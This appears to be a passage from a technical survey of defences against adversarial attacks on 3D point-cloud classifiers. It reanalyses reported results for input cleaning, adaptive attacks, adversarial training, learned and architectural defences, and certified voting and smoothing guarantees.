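DUP-Net makes DGCNN mislabel nearly half of ModelNet40. Wu and colleagues found almost the same drop in accuracy in 2020, from 91.5% to 53.5%. The points DUP-Net adds are the likely cause. DGCNN links each point to a fixed number of neighbours, so in a cloud twice as dense, those links cover about half the area they covered in training. PointNet++, which uses a fixed radius, and PointNet, which doesn't group neighbours, lose only one or two percentage points. Guo and colleagues also attribute the drop to the changed neighbourhoods. If this explanation is right, retraining DGCNN on upsampled clouds, or thinning the clouds back to 1,024 points, should recover most of the lost accuracy.

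IF-Defense has a different weakness. It roughly halves PointNet's accuracy on ScanObjectNN, presumably because its surface network expects complete objects and scans have holes.

These errors can look like successful attacks. On 3DTAB, the KNN attack fools PointCNN 11.3% of the time without a defence and 77.0% of the time with DUP-Net. Every other attack except AOF, whose row is unreliable, succeeds more than 80% of the time against the same defended network. DUP-Net can't have made six different attacks that much stronger, so PointCNN probably mislabels most upsampled clouds, whether or not they were attacked.

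When Zhou and colleagues introduced DUP-Net, they made targeted 3D-Adv clouds on PointNet and passed them to DGCNN, which classified 91.2% correctly without a defence, 68.2% with SRS and 40.7% with DUP-Net. The attack had barely transferred, so the defences caused nearly all of the new errors. They concluded that DUP-Net suits only white-box attacks. Later transfer papers rarely repeat this warning.

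### Correcting for clean error

The earlier formula for adding clean error to an attack's success rate also works in reverse. If the defended target mislabels a share e of the clean clouds and a share F of the attacked ones, the attack's own success rate is

r = (F − e) / (1 − e)

The CoSA and 3DTAB tables don't give e, but it should be no higher than the weakest attack's success rate in each column, since clouds that fail without an attack should also fail with one. For PointCNN under DUP-Net, the weakest attack is KNN, at 77.0%. OPS reaches 88.0%, so its own success rate is at least (88.0 − 77.0) / (100 − 77.0) ≈ 48%. Without a defence, it is 67.5%, so DUP-Net could well hinder OPS even though the raw figure is higher with the defence.

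3D-Adv is the weakest attack in the CoSA table. Its success rate on DGCNN rises from 1.4% without a defence to 11.9% under SRS, 11.5% under SOR and 12.7% under DUP-Net. SOR lowers DGCNN's clean accuracy by only about three points, which can't by itself explain a ten-point rise. The undefended and defended tables probably count successes differently. The defended rates seem to include clouds that DGCNN mislabels even without an attack, which the undefended rate seems to exclude. In tests by Jung and colleagues, DGCNN mislabels 12.5% of clean clouds under SOR, close to 3D-Adv's 11.5%.

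The correction works in either case. The table shows corrected rates for transfer from PointNet to DGCNN on ModelNet40, with a budget of 0.18. These rates are minimums, because the true clean error may be lower than 3D-Adv's rate.

| Attack | No defence | SOR, reported | SOR, corrected | DUP-Net, reported | DUP-Net, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 6.0% | 17.9% | 7.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
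| AdvPC | 22.4% | 16.4% | 5.5% | 19.5% | 7.8% |
| PF-Attack | 24.8% | 25.5% | 15.8% | 21.7% | 10.3% |
| AOF | 29.4% | 36.1% | 27.8% | 35.6% | 26.2% |
| CFG | 39.3% | 41.1% | 33.4% | 42.0% | 33.6% |
| CoSA | 55.1% | 55.2% | 49.4% | 54.7% | 48.1% |

After the correction, cleaning no longer seems to help most of these attacks. It removes up to three quarters of AdvPC's success but at most an eighth of AOF's or CoSA's. This fits how SOR works. It removes stray points, and AOF and CoSA should leave few of them because AOF bends the surface smoothly and CoSA moves many points together through its decoder. HiT-ADV, which also bends whole regions, similarly withstands SOR in white-box tests by Jung and colleagues. PointNet classifies only 16.7% of HiT-ADV's clouds correctly after SOR, but 83.6% after IF-Defense, which moves points back towards an estimated surface.

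The 12.7% success rate for 3D-Adv is hard to reconcile with other papers. Two groups found that DGCNN misclassifies 46% of clean clouds after DUP-Net processes them. If so, 3D-Adv's rate can't be that low under the same setup. Tang and colleagues may have thinned the upsampled clouds or retrained the classifier.

The correction does not resolve the conflict with the MAT-Adv paper. In that paper, AdvPC fools PointNet++ only 0.5% of the time under IF-Defense, so cleaning causes almost no errors on the clouds that Tang, Gao and colleagues counted. The fall in AOF's rate from 24.0% to 6.2% under SOR is therefore real. The larger budget doesn't explain the fall either, because AOF still reaches 36.0% under SOR in the CoSA paper when ε is 0.45.

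The datasets probably matter most. ShapeNet Part has only 16 easily distinguished categories, which leaves classifiers with wide margins, so a cloud that has lost part of its perturbation may be classified correctly again. On ModelNet40, with 40 categories, the weakened perturbation may still be enough to cause an error. A different cut-off for SOR could also contribute. Running both attacks on both datasets with the same SOR settings would settle the question.

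Anyone deciding whether to use a defence should also look at the uncorrected failure rate, because it counts every wrong label, whatever caused it. By that standard, DUP-Net in its usual form is unsuitable for DGCNN and PointCNN. SOR reduces accuracy only slightly and may help a good deal, but on ModelNet40 it does not stop the strongest transfer attacks.

### Attackers who expect the defence

In all the transfer tests above, the attacker ignores the defence. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) studies adaptive attacks, in which the attacker plans for the defence.

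DUP-Net seems hard to attack directly because SOR either keeps or deletes each point, and that choice has no useful gradient. Sun, Koenig and colleagues avoided this problem by treating SOR as a mask. At each step, their attack runs SOR on the current cloud and computes the gradient through the upsampler and classifier only for the points SOR keeps. They tested it on a PointNet protected by DUP-Net.

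| What the attack takes into account | Accuracy with DUP-Net | Average length of perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet only | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PointNet and the upsampler | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| PointNet, the upsampler and SOR | 0.0% | 1.62 |

Accuracy falls from 84.5% to zero, although the attacker has to move the points about twice as far. A perturbation of length 1.62, spread evenly over 1,024 points, moves each point only about 0.05. An ordinary gradient attack with a hard limit of 0.05 on each coordinate reduces accuracy to 0.8% without being adapted to SOR. This attack moves points across the whole cloud instead of creating a few outliers.

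GvG-PointNet++ failed in a similar way. The network predicts the object's centre from each local region and ignores regions whose prediction is far off. When each coordinate could change by at most 0.05, an ordinary attack reduced its accuracy to 5.4%. An attack aimed only at the centre predictions reduced it to 0%, because the network then discarded too many regions to recognise the object.

The high accuracy against the unaware attacker is therefore weak evidence that the defence works. 3D-Adv produces outliers because nothing in its search discourages them, and it can avoid them with only a modest drawback when they become a disadvantage. The same caution applies to PointDP's average accuracy of 75.9%, which seems to have been measured mostly under attacks on the unprotected classifiers, though Sun, Nie and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks against PointDP. One corrupts the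 encoder's code for the object, and the other estimates gradients through the whole noise-removal process. They also report that IF-Defense is vulnerable to stronger attacks than the ones Wu and colleagues used.

These adaptive attacks are white-box, and a transfer attacker doesn't know which defence the target uses. But the common defences are public, so the attacker can put one in front of the surrogate and search for a cloud that still fools the surrogate after cleaning. AdvPC already does something similar with its autoencoder, but its poor results under SOR suggest that a cloud that survives one kind of repair may not survive another.

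An attack designed to beat one defence may also beat related ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested this on images, limiting the change to each pixel value to 4/255. An attack that averaged its gradients over repeated runs of one diffusion purifier transferred to other purifiers, and transferred better than several attacks designed for diffusion defences. The point-cloud equivalent would be to attack PointNet through SOR or PointDP, then test the resulting clouds on a DGCNN protected by IF-Defense. None of the transfer results above comes from such a test, so they probably underestimate what an attacker who plans for a defence could do.

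### Learned cleaning: CausalPC and APC

Newer defences learn to undo attacks or combine several predictions instead of applying a fixed rule. CausalPC, which Yuanmin Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs the classifier on several altered copies of the cloud and combines the outputs. It needs extra training for each dataset. Jung and colleagues wrote their own version because no official code existed. Over eleven attacks on ModelNet40, they measured an average accuracy of 74.8% on PointNet and 77.0% on DGCNN, both lower than with IF-Defense.

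Their own defence, Adversarial Point Counterattack (APC), is a small network that calculates a correction for every point:

1. For each point, it computes features from the point and its nearest neighbours.
2. It pools these into one description of the whole object and combines that with each point's features.
3. It outputs a displacement for each point and adds it to the attacked cloud.

Jung and colleagues trained APC on pairs of clean and attacked clouds and left the classifier unchanged. The loss penalises wrong labels, distance from the clean surface, and any difference between the classifier's internal features for the corrected and clean clouds. APC also runs SOR first. APC takes 0.002 seconds per cloud, compared with 0.3 for DUP-Net and 3.2 for IF-Defense. On ModelNet40, it lowers clean accuracy by one to three percentage points.

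Versions of APC trained on only one attack averaged 86.2% on that attack but 74.8% on the others, so the final version is trained on three quite different attacks: KNN, HiT-ADV and the deletion of salient points. Its headline averages include those three, which favours APC in the comparison with IF-Defense. The table separates out the eight attacks that APC was not trained on.

| Classifier, ModelNet40 | IF-Defense, all eleven | APC, all eleven | IF-Defense, eight unseen | APC, eight unseen |
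|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 80.6% | 84.7% | 83.0% | 85.3% |
| PointNet++ | 82.3% | 84.9% | 84.4% | 86.1% |
| DGCNN | 81.4% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 84.7% |

APC still does well on unseen attacks, but its lead shrinks to 0.6–2.3 points. Its clearer advantages are its speed and its accuracy on ScanObjectNN, where IF-Defense fails even on clean clouds.

Jung and colleagues also used APC to protect classifiers it had not been trained with. A version trained with PointNet averages 83.1% on PointNet++ and 81.5% on DGCNN, both slightly above IF-Defense. Versions trained with PointNet++ or DGCNN reach only 77.2% on PointNet, below IF-Defense's 80.6%. The paper's claim that APC consistently outperforms the other defences across models is therefore too strong for ModelNet40, though it holds on the ScanObjectNN split they tested.

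"Transferable" in the paper's title refers to the defence. All eleven attacks are white-box, and even AdvPC runs directly against the classifier that APC protects. The tests include no adversarial clouds made on a surrogate, and they omit AOF, PF-Attack, CFG, CoSA and OPS. Jung and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are the hardest case, so a defence that stops them should also stop weaker ones. This argument would be more convincing if the attacks had taken APC into account, but they seem to have had access only to the classifier. APC is an ordinary network with usable gradients, and the mask used against DUP-Net would handle the SOR step in front of it. An attacker could also train a copy of APC and attack a surrogate through it.

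## Do defences built into the classifier stop transferred attacks?

The target's owner can train the classifier to tolerate altered clouds instead of cleaning each one. In the approximation by Demontis and colleagues, a small attack raises the target's loss in proportion to the length of the target's own gradient. Training that shortens this gradient should therefore weaken small perturbations from any surrogate, including one the owner knows nothing about. It may do less against the large movements that many transfer attacks make.

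### Adversarial training

Adversarial training solves one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average over (P, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(P + δ), y ) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights. The inner problem is to find the worst altered cloud, as an attacker would, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights so that even this cloud gets the right label. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so each training step attacks the current classifier for a fixed number of iterations, then updates the weights on the attacked clouds, usually together with the clean ones.

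Alonso, Li and Li (2026) give their full training settings in *Beyond Defenses*. They attack each batch with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual stepwise search for a perturbation within a fixed size limit, here a Euclidean length of 0.05. Clean and attacked clouds count equally in training. Judging by the paper's speed comparisons, this takes four to five times as long as ordinary training.

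The defence barely reduces clean accuracy. On ModelNet40, PointNet drops from 89.95% to 89.06%, while PointNet++, DGCNN, CurveNet and PointMLP improve slightly. The small perturbation budget probably helps. If the limit of 0.05 applies to the whole cloud of 2,048 points, spreading it evenly moves each point by only about 0.001, whereas CoSA typically moves a point by 0.068.

The choice of training attack matters at least as much. In *3D-ANC*, Yuanmin Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned classifiers on clouds from IFGM, an iterated gradient attack. DGCNN's accuracy under IFGM rose from 0% to 22.7%, but under AdvPC it fell from 4.3% to 2.5%. PointNet's average accuracy over five attacks fell from 39.5% to 25.3%.

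Hybrid training, which Ji and colleagues proposed in their 2023 benchmark, is meant to avoid this kind of specialisation by training the classifier on several types of adversarial cloud, with points added, moved or deleted. APC was trained on three different attacks for a similar reason. Each extra type adds computing time, and a transferred cloud may still not resemble any of them.

### Transfer to adversarially trained networks

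The most direct evidence on modern transfer attacks comes from Tang and colleagues, who generated adversarial point clouds on PointNet and tested them on adversarially trained versions of other networks. They don't report which attack was used in that training or its budget. The table shows the success rates of the transferred attacks on DGCNN for ModelNet40, with an attack budget of 0.18. The values in the fourth column are calculated, not measured.

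| Attack | No defence | DUP-Net | 0.55 × DUP-Net | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 1.4% | 12.7% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| KNN | 6.0% | 19.9% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| AdvPC | 22.4% | 19.5% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| PF-Attack | 24.8% | 21.7% | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| AOF | 29.4% | 35.6% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| CFG | 39.3% | 42.0% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| CoSA | 55.1% | 54.7% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

At face value, adversarial training works much better than cleaning the input. It cuts CoSA's success rate from 55.1% to 30.1% and CFG's from 39.3% to 23.1%. The benefit is larger after correcting for clean error. If 3D-Adv's 7.0% consists entirely of clouds that DGCNN would mislabel anyway, the corrected success rates under adversarial training are about 25% for CoSA and 17% for CFG.

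However, the last two columns agree to the tenth of a point for six of the seven attacks. Of the 21 rates for DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba, 15 equal 0.55 times the DUP-Net rate. The two defences work in unrelated ways, so there is no reason to expect a fixed ratio between their rates, and independent measurements would be unlikely to match so often. The paper does not explain the pattern. These figures are weak evidence until someone repeats the test.

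The pattern is much weaker in the paper's other settings. Adversarial training lowers CoSA's rate from 58.1% to 34.2% on DGCNN at a budget of 0.45, and from 66.2% to 36.7% on ScanObjectNN at 0.18. The effect is in the same direction, but both results depend on the same training attack, which the paper doesn't name.

Pang and colleagues report that untargeted CFG attacks with PointNet as the source succeed 22.6% of the time under adversarial training. Tang and colleagues report nearly the same rate, 22.3%, for an adversarially trained PointNet. 3D-Adv succeeds only 5.0% of the time against that network. An attacker with direct access to the network would probably do better, so the adversarial clouds probably came from an ordinary PointNet.

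If so, this is a transfer test between two PointNets, and it lacks an ordinarily trained second PointNet as a control. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, 3D-Adv fooled such a model only 5.5% of the time, so its 5.0% success rate here is not evidence that adversarial training helped. CFG's low rate could also come partly from the change of weights. Testing the same point clouds on a second ordinarily trained PointNet would show how much.

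### Training for more distinct features

Liu and Hu designed a defence alongside their Imperceptible Transfer Attack (ITA). They observe that an attacked cloud looks almost the same as the clean one, but its features diverge from the clean cloud's as they pass through the network. Their defence adds two terms to adversarial training, each with a weight of 0.1. One penalises distance between the features of a clean cloud and its attacked version, and between the features of clouds in the same class. The other rewards distance between the features of different classes.

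Suppose a feature is 2 for a clean chair, 6 for a table and 5 for the attacked chair. The first term pulls the 5 back towards 2, and the second pushes the values for chairs and tables further apart.

The table shows how often ITA succeeds when PointNet is the surrogate. DeepSym, from Sun, Koenig and colleagues, replaces the pooling layer of PointNet.

| Training | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
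| Ordinary | 100% | 54.6% | 42.2% |
| Adversarial | 50.0% | 32.8% | 24.9% |
| Adversarial, with DeepSym | 37.4% | 24.8% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial, with the two feature terms | 18.1% | 9.9% | 4.3% |

The fall from 42.2% to 4.3%, which would make this the most effective built-in defence against transferred clouds, may overstate the defence's effect. ITA fools an ordinary PointNet every time, so the first column shows that the PointNet under attack was defended too. If the transferred clouds came from that defended PointNet, most of them had already failed on the surrogate.

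The DeepSym row supports this reading. Liu and Hu say they applied DeepSym only to PointNet, yet the rates on PointNet++ and DGCNN also fall. If those two targets had only ordinary adversarial training in both rows, the improvement must come from a weaker attack on the surrogate.

A real attacker could choose an undefended surrogate, so the figures may overstate the protection. They could also understate it, since Jiang and Chen found that image attacks made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 transferred better than those made on an ordinary one. The missing experiment is to make ITA clouds on an ordinary PointNet and test them on the defended DGCNN.

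Liu and Hu do not specify which attack they used to generate the training clouds. They write that any attack can be used, giving a simple gradient attack and ITA as examples, but training on ITA would give the defence an advantage in this test. They also do not report clean accuracy for the defended networks.

### Changing the architecture

CCN, a network Guanlin Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, is designed to smooth and disrupt adversarial perturbations. Pang and colleagues tested it on ModelNet40 with PointNet as the source model. At a perturbation budget of 0.18, 3D-Adv never fooled CCN, while GeoA3 succeeded 11.25% of the time, PF-Attack 30.0% and CFG 50.6%. At a budget of 0.45, CFG succeeded 66.8% of the time.

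CCN is a separate network, so it is fairer to compare it with other undefended targets than with the attacked PointNet, next to which it looks strong. CFG clouds generated on PointNet fool DGCNN, PCT and CurveNet only 29% to 39% of the time, less often than they fool CCN. PF-Attack also succeeds more often against CCN than against any of those three. Switching from PointNet to PCT, which has no built-in defence, would apparently have protected better against both attacks than switching to CCN.

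### Distilling prompts from three teachers

Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, start from a large network that matches point clouds with text and images. They leave its weights alone and learn only prompts, short sets of numbers fed in alongside the data. Three teachers guide the learning:

- an image encoder that sees the cloud as depth images, where 3D perturbations often lose their effect;
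- a stronger point-cloud network that sees only the clean cloud;
- a text encoder that supplies a description of each class.

The training loss pulls the student's features for a cloud towards each teacher's features for the same object and away from those for other objects. The loss leaves out a teacher on any cloud where the correct label is not among that teacher's top few predictions. The owner discards the teachers after training, so the defence does not slow the classifier down.

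The method is partly adversarial training, because its training data includes PGD-attacked clouds. The paper nevertheless presents it as an alternative to adversarial examples, which take a lot of computation to generate.

This method has a clear transfer test, unlike the next two. Gu and colleagues made adversarial clouds on an ordinary PointNet++ and passed them to the defended networks. The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40 for five of the eight attacks.

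| Attack | PointNet++ itself | No defence | IF-Defense | Adversarial training | Prompt distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 71.0% | 62.9% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| PGD | 89.8% | 69.4% | 62.8% | 89.4% | 89.6% |
| 200 points deleted | 88.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% | 77.7% | 83.5% |
| KNN | 0.1% | 58.4% | 61.6% | 82.1% | 84.5% |
| AOF | 1.5% | 20.6% | 40.8% | 38.1% | 36.2% |
| AdvPC | 3.8% | 18.6% | 38.1% | 29.3% | 26.4% |

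Prompt distillation averages 65.7% accuracy over all eight attacks, against 62.4% for adversarial training. But the PGD and deletion clouds barely fool PointNet++, the surrogate to which the attacker had full access, so they are a poor test of transfer. On the three attacks that nearly always fool the surrogate (KNN, AOF and AdvPC), the two defences are almost equal, at 49.1% and 49.9%. On ScanObjectNN, prompt distillation leads 55.2% to 51.7% on the same three attacks, although its clean accuracy is almost five points lower.

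AOF and AdvPC, the two attacks designed for transfer, still defeat both defences most of the time. IF-Defense does better against them, even though it starts from a much less accurate classifier. Combining it with a more accurate network might work better than either alone, but the paper does not test this.

The adversarially trained baseline may also be weaker than its name suggests. It adds 40,960 parameters on ModelNet40 and 15,360 on ScanObjectNN, or 1,024 per class. These counts match the size of a single output layer, so the training may have changed little beyond that layer.

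The paper reports that the prompt-trained network is 54.9% accurate when AOF attacks it directly, but only 36.2% accurate on AOF clouds transferred from PointNet++. For AdvPC, the figures are 40.0% and 26.4%. An attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as one without, since they could submit the same transferred clouds. The white-box attacks therefore missed more effective perturbations. Good white-box results do not guarantee equally good results on transferred clouds, contrary to the argument Jung and colleagues make for APC.

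### Spreading the classes apart

3D-ANC replaces the classifier's last layer with a set of class directions that are as far apart as possible. For K classes, the cosine between any two directions is

−1 / (K − 1)

With three classes, the class vectors are 120 degrees apart. With the 40 classes of ModelNet40, every pair is about 91.5 degrees apart. The idea comes from neural collapse, the tendency of well-trained networks to arrange their features this way when every class has the same number of examples.

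ModelNet40 is unbalanced and contains similar classes, such as desks and tables. Huang and colleagues therefore let the whole set of directions rotate during training while keeping the angles between them fixed. They also add a loss that moves each cloud's features towards the average for its own class and away from the nearest other class. If the features' cosine similarities to these are 0.8 and 0.5 respectively, the loss is −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, and it falls as the gap widens. At inference, they first apply statistical outlier removal (SOR).

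On ModelNet40, DGCNN's average accuracy over five attacks rises from 27.2% to 80.9%, and its clean accuracy rises from 88.9% to 90.9%. On ShapeNet, DGCNN's clean accuracy also rises, but PointNet's falls from 78.6% to 74.1% and PCT's from 77.5% to 76.0%.

Huang and colleagues report only attacks made directly on the defended classifiers, not attacks transferred from a surrogate. DGCNN correctly classifies 81.3% of the clouds AdvPC generates, but AdvPC is used there as a white-box attack.

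The white-box results also call for caution because they vary widely between attacks. IFGM fools an ordinary DGCNN every time, and SI-Adv, the surface-sliding attack, does so 97.5% of the time. Against 3D-ANC, IFGM's success rate falls to 15.7%, but SI-Adv's falls only to 71.6%. SOR explains little of IFGM's drop, because an ordinary DGCNN with SOR classifies only 11.9% of IFGM's clouds correctly.

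SI-Adv may move the points further, or the new last layer may give IFGM uninformative gradients, so that the attack stalls even though harmful movements exist. A transfer test would help distinguish these explanations, because clouds made on an ordinary DGCNN would not depend on the defended network's gradients.

### Keeping predictions steady under small changes

Alonso and colleagues blame adversarial weakness on networks whose features change a lot when the surface barely does. Their method, Manifold-Aligned Point Recognition (MAPR), gives the classifier extra measurements at each point, including an estimate of curvature and averages over progressively wider neighbourhoods. It then makes a second copy of each cloud, slightly rotated and jittered, and adds the penalty

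D(p, p′) / ( ‖Φ(P) − Φ(P′)‖² + c )

D measures the difference between the predicted probabilities p and p′, Φ stands for the extra measurements, and c is a small constant. If D is 0.02, the penalty is 0.2 when the denominator is 0.1 and 0.05 when it is 0.4. The network may change its prediction only when the geometry changes.

The measurements as printed do not fully match this aim. One is meant to describe the density of the points, but it multiplies a vector of ones by a matrix whose rows each sum to 1, so it always equals 1. The neighbourhood averages use coordinates, which change when the object rotates, so a rotation enlarges the denominator and weakens the penalty even though the shape is the same.

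Even so, MAPR's extra measurements and penalty work well together. MAPR raises average accuracy over eight attacks and five networks by 20.0 points on ModelNet40 and 8.8 on ScanObjectNN, without any adversarial examples in training. It also trains about twice as fast as adversarial training. PointNet's average accuracy rises from 37.9% to 39.1% with the extra measurements alone, to 42.5% with the penalty alone and to 53.1% with both.

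Seven of the eight attacks are ordinary white-box attacks. The eighth, T-PGD, averages gradients over several surrogates and uses momentum to improve transfer. The table shows accuracy under T-PGD, averaged over the five networks.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | MAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 26.6% | 34.7% | 46.9% |
| ScanObjectNN | 12.2% | 12.3% | 12.1% |

MAPR helps considerably on CAD models but not at all on scans. It is unclear how far these results measure transfer, because the main text does not name the surrogates. On ModelNet40, an ordinary PointNet's accuracy is 2.35% under T-PGD but 11.35% under the white-box PGD attack with a limit on each coordinate. This suggests that T-PGD's surrogates included PointNet, unless the two attacks used different settings.

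### Guarantees for a limited number of changed points

All these defences could fail against an attack nobody has tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the label. One example is PointGuard (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021), which classifies many small random samples of the cloud and outputs the label with the most votes.

An attacker who changes r of the n points can affect only the samples that contain at least one of them. If each sample has k points, the share of samples with no changed point is

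q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. At worst, every affected sample switches from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner then loses at most 1 − q of the votes and the runner-up gains at most 1 − q. The label is therefore safe if

winner's share − runner-up's share > 2(1 − q)

Suppose a cloud has 1,024 points, each sample contains 16, and the classifier labels 80% of the samples "chair" and 15% "stool". If an attacker changes ten points, q is about 0.854, so at most 14.6% of the samples are affected. The share for "chair" stays at or above 65.4% and the share for "stool" reaches at most 29.6%, so the label cannot change, wherever the ten points go. With the original lead of 65 percentage points, the guarantee holds for up to 24 changed points. In practice, the owner estimates the shares from a finite number of samples, so the guarantee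 has a small chance of error.

Even a unanimous vote protects against at most 43 changed points in this example. That would be enough against the attack by Kim and colleagues on a typical cloud, since it moves an average of 36 points on PointNet. But transfer attacks usually move most or all of the cloud. If all 1,024 points move, every sample consists entirely of altered points, so q is 0 and the winner would need a lead of more than 200%. Even with samples of one point each, a unanimous vote protects against fewer than 512 changed points.

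The proof doesn't cover transfer attacks, though voting may still work against them. A certificate for these attacks would have to limit how far the points move instead of how many of them move.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for images in 2019, gives a guarantee of this kind. The classifier votes on many copies of the input, each with random normal noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. The label is safe as long as the Euclidean length of the whole displacement stays below

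R = (σ/2) · ( z(p₁) − z(p₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and z(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 99% and 1%, R = 0.05 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.23.

That is too small for these attacks. 3D-Adv's average displacement has a length of 0.30, and AdvPC's on PointNet is 0.72. If CoSA moves every point by its typical 0.068, the total displacement has a length of 0.068 × √1,024 ≈ 2.2. Covering that with the same vote shares would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.94. In an object of radius 1, that much noise would leave almost nothing of the shape recognisable.
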